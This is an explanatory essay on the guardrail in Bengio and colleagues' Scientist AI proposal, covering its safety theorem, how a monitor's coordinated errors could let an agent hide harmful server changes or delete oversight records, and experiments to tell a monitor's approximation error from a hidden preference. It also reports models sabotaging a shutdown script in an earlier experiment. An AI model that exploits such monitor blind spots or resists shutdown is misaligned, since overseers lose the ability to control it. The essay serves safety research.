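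Between the predictor and the world stands a guardrail, which uses the predictor's own estimates to decide whether to release an answer. The designers choose a harmful event $H$. The guardrail then compares the probability of $H$ if the answer goes out with its probability if the system withholds the answer:

$$\Delta=\Big[\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\Big]_+$$

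Here $\operatorname{logit}p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The system withholds the answer if $\Delta$ is at least $\alpha$, a threshold that the designers set. If releasing an answer raises the estimated chance of harm from 1% to 2%, $\Delta$ is 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. If the predictor returns the same probability in both cases, $\Delta$ is zero and the system releases the answer whenever $\alpha$ is above zero.

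### What counts as dangerous, and how the bound works

Many acceptable answers could still add up to a harmful result, so Bengio and colleagues define danger over the whole period of use. They compare the chance of $H$ when the guarded system operates with its chance when the system never answers:

$$a_H(Q)=\Big[\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid\text{guarded answers})-\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid\text{no answers})\Big]_+$$

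A predictor is dangerous if $a_H(Q)$ exceeds a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$. For example, if the guarded answers raise the chance of $H$ from 0.1% to 1%, $a_H$ is 2.3, and the predictor is dangerous if the limit is 1. The guardrail uses the predictor's estimates, while this definition uses the posterior's. A predictor can therefore be dangerous because it underestimates harms that an ideal reasoner would have inferred from the data.

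The safety theorem limits the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any step $t$:

$$\Pr(Q_t\text{ is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands with similar values of $J$. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialisation. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction within a band. At every step, the dangerous fraction in each band is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, and so is the average over all bands.

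Suppose at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this fraction by at most 1,000. Then the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

The theorem therefore depends on arguments that both factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly in practice. They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because only a few of the many ways to be wrong would keep a harmful plan going. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to stay moderate because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points toward the dangerous predictors. The intuition, as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI*, is that a persistent goal requires many coordinated choices, each suited to its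 circumstances, and a random network is unlikely to make them.

A weaker result does not depend on the claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and using it behind the guardrail becomes as safe as using the posterior there. This result does not cover a predictor whose training ends earlier. Both results hold only if the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail, which designers would have to check or assume for each kind of harm.

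The paper excludes harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute", as well as deliberate misuse, adversarial questions and harms that the posterior does not predict. But it does not exclude coordinated mistakes that have an innocent cause. Bengio and colleagues apply their argument both to errors from a hidden goal and to ordinary approximation error, because in either case the harm requires a structured pattern of wrong answers. If the server monitor's ignorance lets the agent escape oversight, it counts as dangerous under their definition, so they must show that such ignorance is rare, too.

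### One rule can govern many judgments

To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms its users. For the harm to succeed, the guardrail must wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

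$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume the errors are independent. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual fraction of predictors with the whole pattern, no matter how the errors depend on one another.

The fraction of predictors that make every error depends heavily on how the errors are related. If one mislearned rule governs all 10,000 judgments, predictors make every error if they have the rule and none otherwise, and the fraction is 0.01. With three independent rules it is $10^{-6}$, and with ten it is $10^{-20}$. Even a small chance that one rule governs all the judgments therefore largely determines the overall fraction. If this happens in only one case in a million, the fraction is still at least $10^{-8}$.

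*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* contains an earlier version of the multiplication, based on the board game Go. Bengio supposes that one move in 100 is good and that a player needs about 100 good moves to win, so a random player wins with probability $10^{-200}$. The analogy fits a harm that needs a different answer in each situation, because a good move depends on the position. It fits a guardrail less well, because a guardrail can wrongly approve 10,000 replies by repeating the same error.

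Assuming that a network's errors are independent can make one-sided errors seem far less likely than they are. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early on the Waterbirds image dataset, the network was right on 93.8% of images overall but wrong on about 93% of waterbirds on land. If errors were independent and equally likely on every image, the chance of at least 93 errors in 100 such pictures would be about $10^{-102}$. These errors were common because the same cue influenced all the answers. The network was not trained to approximate a posterior, and its training gave no extra weight to the rare group, so this result does not show how often a Scientist AI would fail in this way.

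The paper's appendix defines a quantity that can represent shared rules, the *harm coordination dimension* $m_H$. It is the effective number of independent harm-relevant errors that must occur together. Bengio and colleagues give the number of critical wrong approvals as an example, which would make $m_H$ 10,000 for the chatbot. But if one rule governs all those approvals, the effective number of independent errors is 1.

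A more detailed bound in the appendix limits the dangerous fraction within a single loss band $B$:

$$\exp\big[K_B(t)+K_B^{\mu}+\log N_H(B)-d_B\Psi_B\big].$$

The negative term, $d_B\Psi_B$, makes dangerous predictors rare. It is the number of ways in which predictors in the band can differ, $d_B$, multiplied by a rate, $\Psi_B$. $N_H(B)$ counts the different patterns of error that would cause the harm. $K_B^{\mu}$ measures how much more often random initialisation produces those patterns than a neutral reference distribution would. $K_B(t)$ measures how much the information available to training, such as gradients and curvature, happens to single out dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues expect $d_B\Psi_B$ to be far larger than all the other terms because $d_B$ is roughly the number of possible questions.

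In the simplest version of the geometric model, a predictor's deviations from the posterior point in a random direction among $d_B$ dimensions, of which $m_H$ matter for the harm. On average, $m_H/d_B$ of the squared deviation falls on those $m_H$ dimensions. If this average is 1% and the errors are dangerous only when the share reaches 10%, the chance of danger depends on the number of dimensions. With a million dimensions and $m_H=10{,}000$, it is less than $10^{-15{,}000}$. With 100 dimensions and $m_H=1$, it is about 0.1%. If a network's answers to a million questions follow mostly from 100 learned rules, the second estimate is probably more accurate.

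Bengio and colleagues remark on a related weakness involving *flat directions*, which are ways of changing a predictor that barely change its loss. If the harmful errors lie along flat directions that many predictors share, $\Psi_B$ shrinks and dangerous predictors are no longer so rare. Errors about rare harms fit this description. In the server example, a monitor can miss every harmful change and add only 0.001 to its squared error. Complexity makes the problem worse, because training may correct these errors last even when they do affect the loss.

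Learning biases could enlarge either factor in the main bound. Mingard and colleagues found that random networks tend to compute simple functions. If a simple function underestimates the harm, $R_{\text{shell}}$ may be large before training begins. If gradient descent reliably learns single conditions before their combination, most networks may pass through a stage where they fail to predict the harm. The theorem covers every training step, so $C_{\text{bad}}$ would have to be large enough to allow for that stage. Training needs no information about the consequences of the predictor's answers in either case.

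Giving the same low number for every question about harm is the most thoroughly coordinated underestimate, and also one of the simplest functions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could not do without incredible luck. But a random network could easily give nearly the same answer whether or not a reply is sent. Used as a guardrail for a harmful chatbot, such a network would approve almost everything, and the chatbot would supply the planning. $R_{\text{shell}}$ could be large for this use because it takes the worst band, including bands with very high loss. The detailed bound is better here because designers can consider only the bands that training reaches.

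### How the proposal tries to prevent such errors

Bengio and colleagues require questions about safety to carry at least a minimum share of the training weight, which directly counters flat directions. If engineers gave the harmful server changes a tenth of the weight instead of a thousandth, a monitor that missed them all would have a squared error of about 0.1, which training would very likely reduce. However, the requirement applies to safety questions as a group. If only one safety question in 1,000 involves the dangerous combination, that combination can still have almost no weight. To give it more, engineers would have to know about the combination in advance or search for it.

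Weighting questions also differs from weighting answers. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a classifier that gives one class double weight "does have a preference", and this would apply to the weighted Guardian of Feng and colleagues. The safety requirement for Scientist AI gives certain questions more weight whatever their answers are, so the posterior remains the best set of answers and there is no upward push like the Guardian's.

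Another reply is that if the predictor's estimates are close to 50% at the start of training, it is unlikely to begin with the very low harm estimates that a dangerous error requires. This helps a guardrail that blocks everything above a fixed probability of harm. It helps less with the guardrail in the theorem, which compares the estimates with and without release, because the difference is zero if both are 50%.

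The starting value of 50% may not last long either. The average answer is one of the easiest things for a network to learn, so training can quickly move the estimates to the base rate of harm, which may be very low. Networks can also revert to the base rate later, when they face unfamiliar questions.

Bengio, by contrast, told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI's probabilities would be far from 0 and 1 on topics it knows too little about. This is often true of the posterior, which still gave a 20% chance of harm after three harmless examples. But a trained network may not behave like the posterior on questions far from its training data. Whether training toward the posterior stops the network from reverting to a low base rate is an empirical question.

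The proposal also relies on wide safety margins and on withholding answers when uncertainty is large. Bengio said in his talk that the system should not carry out an action if the AI is unsure whether the action is harmful. A margin protects against errors smaller than itself. If the correct harm estimate is 6% and the predictor returns 4%, lowering the cut-off from 5% to 3% prevents the mistake. The 3% cut-off would still fail at the stage where the server monitor returns 2.8% for a change that is certain to do harm.

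For the guardrail that compares two estimates, lowering $\alpha$ provides the margin. If the predictor has reverted to the base rate for both, no positive threshold will block the answer, and a threshold of zero would block every answer. Abstention therefore needs a separate sign that the predictor can't handle the case. The plan includes estimates of the predictor's own error, but a network would also learn those, and they could miss the same cases, as confidence did in the experiments by Shah and colleagues.

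Designers can choose what a network falls back on when an input is unfamiliar, as Kang, Setlur and colleagues did in their abstention experiment. For example, they could train a guardrail on data in which the typical unfamiliar action is harmful. The guardrail would then block many harmless actions, and its raw estimates would no longer be accurate probabilities unless the system corrected for the altered mix of harmful and harmless actions.

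The Explainer may be the most useful safeguard against complex harms. It could generate separate questions about whether the change grants administrator rights, whether the server holds the log and whether anyone else has a copy. The predictor may answer each of these correctly long before it learns their combination, and a chain of reasoning could then combine the answers. The training objective also penalises answers that conflict with one another, which discourages some mislearned rules. The Explainer only helps if it raises the relevant questions, and a wrong rule can still be consistent across all the questions in training.

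Finally, the guardrail may face an agent that looks for its mistakes. The guardrail's errors then don't have to be coordinated, because the agent can select the actions on which the guardrail is wrong. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial case is hopeless because neural networks always make some mistakes. He plans to train the agent and the guardrail together so that training does not push the agent toward actions on which the guardrail is unreliable. The proof in the 2026 paper covers only the predictor, and the safety of agents built on it remains future work.

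### Criticism from outside

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the earlier proposal, argues that a system cannot learn the correct causal model from passive data without either acting in the world or making causal assumptions. This matters for the guardrail, which must estimate what would happen if the system released an answer. A predictor that had learned only correlations might misjudge how the outcome of releasing the answer would differ from that of withholding it. A commenter points out that useful assumptions are available, such as that causes usually precede effects and that people mostly use causal language correctly. The author responds that these would let the system collect known causal claims but not discover many new ones. Bengio answers that the training data can include records of what other agents did and what followed, so the predictor can learn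 from interventions without making them.

The post also objects that truthful answers can be dangerous. An honest system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail should catch this if it detects the risk, so the objection is strongest for harms that the predictor underestimates.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that critics expect the approach to be less rigorous in practice than in theory and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. In the interview, he doubted whether a system that learned the factual form mostly from mathematics and science would apply it correctly to psychology or politics. Bengio replied that if the system failed, it would probably be by having too little confidence. That would be safe, but only if its answers showed the low confidence.

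The meaning of a statement could also drift, so that "this will harm the user" comes to mean something narrower than the designers intended. Bengio said in his talk that he could not completely rule this out, though he had arguments against it and suggested tests for it. Such drift would be a single mislearned rule that affects every judgment about harm. The 2026 paper argues that only drift aligned with the harmful event is dangerous and that such drift should be rare. Whether it is rare depends again on how many independent errors the harm requires.

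The theorem may not cover the first versions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee holds only if developers train the system from scratch, although he expects the cheaper route of starting from an existing language model to work well enough in practice. A monitor built from an existing model could inherit mistakes that many language models share.

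## Can a preference be inferred from a record of errors alone?

An investigator who suspects that a predictor has a preference often has only a record of its past predictions and the outcomes. Economists have long studied such records. Surveys of forecasters often show errors that are mostly in one direction, and many studies concluded that the forecasters were irrational, but such errors can also be deliberate. For example, a shop loses sales if it orders too little stock and pays for storage if it orders too much. If lost sales cost more, a sensible forecast of demand will be too high most of the time.

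### From errors back to a loss function

Tests of forecasters usually assume a loss function, such as squared error, and check whether the forecasts minimise it. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) instead start with a family of loss functions and estimate which member would make the forecasts rational. Their method does not require seeing the model behind the forecasts.

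One simple family charges $a$ for each unit by which a forecast is too high and $b$ for each unit by which it is too low. Raising the forecast slightly costs $a$ whenever the outcome $y$ lies below it and saves $b$ whenever the outcome lies above it. At the best forecast $f$, these balance:

$$a\,\Pr(y<f)=b\,\Pr(y>f).$$

If overshooting is penalized four times as heavily as undershooting, the best forecast is too low 80% of the time. An investigator can also work backwards from forecasts that are too low 80% of the time to infer a penalty ratio of 80 to 20, or 4. The estimate is rough when the record is short. With 100 independent forecasts, the true share could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, which puts the ratio between about 2.6 and 7.3.

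The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the distribution of outcomes. A network that has smoothed away a peak can leave the same record of errors even if it penalizes errors in both directions equally. Suppose a server's load at its daily peak is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster who penalizes overprediction four times as heavily as underprediction picks 91.6, the value that the load exceeds 80% of the time. A network trained on a symmetric loss might also predict 91.6 because it has smoothed the peak. The calculation would estimate a penalty ratio of 4 for both.

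More varied data can separate these two explanations. At the overnight trough, blurring makes the forecasts too high, whereas a forecaster who always weighs overshooting against undershooting in the same ratio would still be too low 80% of the time. So if the errors change sign, the investigator can reject a fixed ratio. But a preference that varies could still fit the network's record, if overshooting is worse than undershooting at the peak and less serious at the trough.

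Such an estimate can be misleading, as the monitor that returns 2.9% for every action shows. Routine actions do harm 1% of the time and unusual ones 20%. Under a weighted loss like the Guardian's, 2.9% would be the best score for routine actions if missed harms counted about three times as much as false alarms, and for unusual actions if false alarms counted about eight times as much as missed harms. The estimate would therefore describe the monitor as cautious about routine actions and reckless about unusual ones, when it only returns the overall average.

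*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005) shows that even a slight asymmetry in a forecaster's loss makes standard tests of rationality unreliable, leaving them little ability to distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one with asymmetric loss. The paper also calculates how much forecast inefficiency would produce the same test result as a given degree of asymmetry. It proposes testing rationality and the loss function together, within a flexible but limited family of loss functions. The family must be limited because, if the penalty for an error can vary freely from case to case, almost any record of errors is rational under some loss function.

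### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without such limits, behaviour does not constrain preferences at all. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. Its model splits a person into a reward function $R$, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning defects. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$.

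For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof simply takes a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Three extreme pairs therefore fit whatever the observer sees:

- a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward, with a reward that is always zero
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else
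- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else

For a monitor whose estimates are too low, these explanations would mean that it wants nothing and has fixed habits, that it values giving exactly the answers it gives, or that it dislikes those answers and always picks what it dislikes most. More data of the same kind would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

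Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For any pair that fits, a few extra lines added to its shortest program can run the planner on the reward, obtain $\pi$, and rewrite $\pi$ as one of the extreme pairs. The shortest program for an extreme pair is therefore never much longer than the one for the simplest pair that fits.

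Reversing the preference adds just as little to the length of the description. Let $-p$ be the planner that flips the sign of any reward it receives and then acts as $p$ would. Applying $-p$ to $-R$ flips the sign twice and gives the same behaviour as applying $p$ to $R$. So a monitor that can be described as valuing safety and reasoning badly can also be described as valuing harm and reasoning badly in the opposite way. Both descriptions imply the same answers and are almost equally long.

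Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to include the strength of every bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this as a conjecture. It is the weakest step, because a long description can still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour if the behaviour really does come from those preferences and biases. The sign reversal does not depend on the conjecture and is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot distinguish a preference from its opposite.

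It is easier to establish that a monitor's answers have an outcome-directed distortion than to identify the preference behind it, because the distortion depends only on how the answers would change if their consequences changed. Someone who knew the monitor's answers under every possible set of consequences could tell whether the distortion exists without identifying the preference. But a log kept under one set of consequences does not show how the monitor would answer under the others.

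### Adding assumptions or knowledge of the mechanism

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what people value or how they reason. They call these assumptions normative because observations alone cannot supply them. The most common existing method assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose an option more often the better it is for them. This method goes wrong when someone keeps making the same mistake, because it counts the mistake as a preference. Other methods assume a specific defect, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate its strength along with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, because people routinely judge what others want and their judgments often agree.

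Noisy rationality, the assumption that an agent departs from its preferences only through random errors, would be a poor assumption for neural networks. Smoothing lowers a network's estimates around a peak every time, and a method that allows only for random errors would treat those repeated underestimates as a preference.

Knowing how a system works may not remove the need for assumptions. On the AI Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. Trained networks are easier in one respect, because developers wrote the loss function and can inspect the training data. An economist has to infer how heavily a forecaster weighs overshooting, whereas the corresponding weight in the Guardian is a number in the code. Anyone can calculate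 how far that weight should raise the scores, subtract the effect, and study the remaining errors.

Knowledge of the training also affects how likely a preference is before anyone looks at the errors. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{record}\mid\text{preference})}{\Pr(\text{record}\mid\text{ignorance})}.$$

If a preference and a learning bias predict the record of errors equally well, the record doesn't change the odds between them. If nothing in training rewarded a monitor for outcomes, an investigator might start with odds of 1 to 1,000 that it has a preference. A pattern of errors ten times as likely under a preference as under a bias would raise those odds only to 1 to 100. If the developers had rewarded the monitor for satisfying users, the investigator might start at even odds, and the same pattern would raise them to 10 to 1.

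### Do consistent errors indicate a goal?

Hägele and colleagues looked at a different feature of the record, whether a model makes the same error each time. In most of their experiments, they put each question to a model at least 30 times, each with a new random seed. On multiple-choice tests, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt. They then split the error into bias, which comes from the model's central answer, and variance, which comes from departures from it. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of total error that is variance.

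The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all much less capable than those of late 2026. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a forum post, argues that these experiments leave the paper's conclusion underdetermined. Questions with longer reasoning also tend to be harder, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge as a difficulty. To control for this, they split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

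Longer reasoning may be a symptom of error-incoherence rather than its cause. A model may reason for longer when its answer is already unstable. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

The bigger problem for inferring preferences is that the paper interprets bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post by RobertM, objects that a lack of ability also causes bias. It uses an example from the paper, in which Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the transformers grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The smallest ones consistently missed the target because they could not follow the procedure for long, and there is no reason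 to think they were aiming somewhere else. The post adds that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent.

One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

Errors can be consistent even across models from different companies. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 language models to rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and their ratings were often negatively related to how much the pupils learned. Combining the models' ratings made this worse. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. Hardy and Kim attribute much of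 the error to shared pretraining, because transcripts of real lessons are almost absent from text on the internet. It is hard to name an outcome that the models could be pursuing through these consistent errors.

Hägele and colleagues themselves divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The mesa part is the average gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the spec part is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. For example, unusual actions might do harm 20% of the time, while the training labels record harm in only 12% of them because some damage went unnoticed. If the network predicts 5%, the spec part is −8 percentage points and the mesa part is −7.

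The word "mesa" comes from "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues an objective of its own. But the mesa part also includes everything a network failed to learn because of simplicity bias, spectral bias or a lack of training. The spec part is also mixed, since it would include both the unnoticed damage and a reward for pleasing users, and only the reward depends on outcomes. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks were sound, so nearly all the bias they measured should belong to the mesa part. On science exams and coding tasks, the obvious explanation for that bias is that the models didn't know the answer.

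### The dispute over the measure

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, dispute the measure itself. In the multiple-choice tests behind the paper's main results on model size, each answer is a single letter. Let $g$ be the share of samples that give the correct answer and $m$ the share that give the model's most common answer. Graham and colleagues show that for one question,

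$$\text{error-incoherence}\approx\frac{1-m}{1-g}.$$

If the most common answer is correct, $m$ equals $g$ and the measure is about 1, no matter how rarely the model errs. Graham and colleagues confirmed this by running the original code on invented answers to a question with three options. Eight correct answers out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum. Eight identical wrong answers out of nine scored 0.125, and an even split across the three options scored 0.940.

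A better model can look less coherent on this measure, which over a whole test is roughly the number of samples that depart from the model's usual answers, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each. The weaker one always gives the same wrong answer to 50 of them and answers the other 50 correctly eight times out of ten. It has 100 departures and 600 wrong answers, so it scores 0.17. The stronger one always answers the first 50 correctly and gets the other 50 right nine times out of ten. Its 50 departures are its only wrong answers, so it scores 1.

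Graham and colleagues re-analysed the data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. They compared the smallest and largest models in three families on the hardest fifth of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Error-incoherence was higher in the largest model for two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but the other four measures were lower in the largest model for every family. The result was the same on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

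This is strong evidence against the claim that larger models become less consistent on hard multiple-choice questions. It does not directly test the finding about longer reasoning, part of which comes from coding tasks that are scored differently. It also shows why the measure is poorly suited to detecting goals, since a network gets the same low score whether it repeats a wrong answer out of ignorance or in pursuit of a goal.

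Inconsistent answers do not rule out a preference either. Graham and colleagues discuss two other reasons answers might vary: ambiguity and indifference. In an earlier experiment, models sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Most of this behaviour disappeared in later tests, when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

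An indifferent model can also appear to have a preference if the record contains only forced choices. When researchers forced models to choose which country's citizens to save, the models picked some countries more often than others. But when another team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions that leave little room for ambiguity or indifference, and asked each one 20 times. On average, the 16 frontier models held the equivalent of 1.06 incompatible positions per question. Models fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour contradicted themselves much more. When asked who it was, a model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Researchers use such models as examples of misalignment, so even deliberately trained misbehaviour does not reliably produce consistent answers.

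### What a record can still show

A record is most informative when an investigator can use it to compare actions that differ in rarity and complexity but have equal stakes. The investigator sorts logged actions by how common they were in training, how many conditions determine the correct answer, and how much harm a mistake would cause. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, the investigator can sort only by what was known before the outcome. The table gives made-up average errors, in percentage points, for actions of equal complexity.

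| Kind of action | Monitor that is only ignorant | Monitor that also favours release when stakes are high |
|---|---|---|
| Common, low stakes | −1 | −1 |
| Common, high stakes | −1 | −9 |
| Rare, low stakes | −12 | −12 |
| Rare, high stakes | −12 | −20 |

Common actions with high stakes are the most useful cases, because the monitor had many chances to learn about them. There may be hardly any such actions, because serious harms tend to be rare and many depend on several conditions at once, as with the server changes that would let an agent hide its actions. A preference might also affect only rare actions, where training has the least chance to correct it.

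Even if there are enough kinds of action, there may be too few examples of each. Suppose the rare actions do harm 30% of the time and the log contains 100 with low stakes and 100 with high stakes. The difference between the two observed harm rates has a standard error of 6.5 points, nearly as large as the 8-point gap in the table. With about 600 of each, the standard error would fall to 2.6 points. Complexity is also hard to measure, since the number of conditions is only a rough guide to what is hard for a network to learn.

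Another check is whether the errors balance over the training data. If low estimates for unusual actions come with slightly high ones for routine actions, the pattern is consistent with ignorance, because ordinary training makes the predicted and actual totals match. An overall shortfall needs another explanation, but early stopping or a weighted loss is more likely than a preference. Balanced errors don't rule out a preference either, because a monitor could offset underestimates of risk for actions that weaken oversight with slight overestimates for everything else.

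Investigators can also test whether rescaling removes the errors, by replacing each score with the rate of harm observed at that score. This would correct much of GraphCast's error on extreme weather, for example. Rescaling fails when actions with the same score carry different risks. Suppose a monitor scores two groups of actions at 5%. Actions that leave oversight intact do harm 5% of the time, and actions that weaken it do harm 20% of the time. No adjustment to the score can correct both groups. The gap shows investigators which actions to examine, but it may exist only because the monitor never learned the feature that distinguishes the groups.

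Successful rescaling does not rule out a preference either. Suppose a forecaster puts a server's peak load at 91.6, which is too low by 8.4 on average, although the error varies from day to day. Adding 8.4 to each forecast would bring the average error to zero, even if the forecaster had guessed low because overshooting was expensive.

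## Which experiments tell an approximation error from a preference?

A log records what a predictor did under one set of consequences, after one training run. Experiments can vary the consequences or the way the network learns. Broadly, an outcome-directed distortion should change when the consequences change, while an approximation error should shrink when the network learns better. Each test can give the wrong result, so investigators would usually need several.

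### Swapping the consequences

Reversing the action monitor's wiring is a simple test of this kind. A more careful version also holds rarity and complexity fixed.

Suppose a monitor estimates the probability that a command will delete the files in its target folder. Investigators collect commands, half of a kind common in the training data and half of a rare kind. The result depends on the same number of conditions for every command. For half of each kind, the folder holds records that people use to oversee an agent, so deleting them is harmful, and for the rest it holds temporary files that are harmless to delete. The correct probability is 90% in all four groups.

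The table gives made-up average errors in log-odds. On this scale 90% is 2.2, so an error of −2.0 leaves 0.2, which is 55%.

| Command | Deletion is | Only rarity matters | Only the outcome matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | harmless | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Common | harmful | −0.1 | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| Rare | harmless | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Rare | harmful | −2.0 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

If rarity causes the errors, they differ only between common and rare commands, whereas if the outcome causes them, they differ only between harmless and harmful deletions. An investigator who looked only at rare, harmful deletions could not tell the explanations apart, because either cause would produce a large underestimate.

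Log-odds matter here because percentages can show a false interaction. In the last column, the outcome lowers the log-odds by 1.5 for both common and rare commands. In percentages, the same change is a drop from 89% to 65% for common commands and from 55% to 21% for rare ones, so the preference would seem to affect rare commands more.

The test can indicate a preference in a network that has none. If folders of oversight records were usually write-protected in the training data, an ideal predictor would also give a lower chance of deletion for them. To check for this, investigators could train two networks on data that differ only in the roles of two folders, A and B. In one dataset, A holds the oversight records and B holds the temporary files, and in the other the roles are swapped. Errors that move with the oversight records depend on what the folder is for, provided that both roles were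 equally common and equally well protected in the data, while errors that stay with folder A depend on something else about that folder.

The test can also miss a real preference, because a network cannot respond to a swap that its input doesn't reveal. If the one-sided errors came from rewards during training, as with the monitor rewarded for keeping users satisfied, investigators would have to train another monitor with users who like blocked actions and see whether the errors change sign.

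### Symmetry between possible futures

Bengio and colleagues express their definition of consequence-invariance as an equation. Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling of possible futures that keeps the past and all prior probabilities the same. For every such relabelling and every question $y$ with context $x$, the predictor $Q$ must satisfy

$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x).$$

For example, suppose a fair coin will decide which of two identical companies wins a contract. Swapping heads and tails swaps which company wins, so the predictor must give the same answer to every question about one company as to the matching question about the other.

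The main illustration is a random walk. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one place left or right at each step. A predictor announces the probability that the next step goes right, and the announcement sets that probability, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any probability it announces in this range is therefore correct. A log of predictions and outcomes would show perfect calibration even if the predictor were steering the marker.

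The mirror image of this world, with left and right exchanged, is just as likely under the prior. So the chance of moving right from position $z$ must equal the chance of moving left from position $-z$:

$$Q(\text{right}\mid z)=1-Q(\text{right}\mid -z).$$

The table applies this to four predictors.

| Predictor | Chance of right at −2 | At 0 | At 2 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
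| Pulls toward 3 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Leans slightly right everywhere | 55% | 55% | 55% | No |
| Pulls toward 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |

A predictor that steers toward 3 fails the mirror test, because to pass it would have to steer equally hard toward −3. But a predictor that steers toward the centre passes, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The mirror leaves 0 where it is, so the test cannot expose a preference for 0, even one with a large effect. After 100 steps, an unsteered marker is typically about 10 places from the start, while steering toward 0 keeps it within about 1.4.

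The test passes a predictor that gives the same answer to every question but fails one that leans slightly right, even though that lean may be only an approximation error, like the uneven forecast for a fair coin.

More symmetries make the condition stronger. In another version of the example, the marker moves around a ring and a random shift sets its starting point. All positions are then equivalent, so an invariant predictor cannot steer toward any of them, including 0.

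The symmetry condition rarely applies to real harms, because exchanging "the user is harmed" with "the user is unharmed" would change much else about the world, leaving no matched case to compare. Bengio and colleagues call the condition a specification, not a practical black-box test, because exposing a violation requires finding a symmetry that maps the relevant event to a different one. Investigators can sometimes create such a symmetry, for example by flipping a coin to choose which of two matched folders holds the oversight records.

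### Varying whether anyone will use the answer

Investigators can also ask the same question twice, once with a note that the answer will decide whether an action runs and once with a note that nobody will read it. If the error comes from approximation, it should be the same both times, whereas a network that distorts its answers to get the action run should do so only when the answer decides whether it runs.

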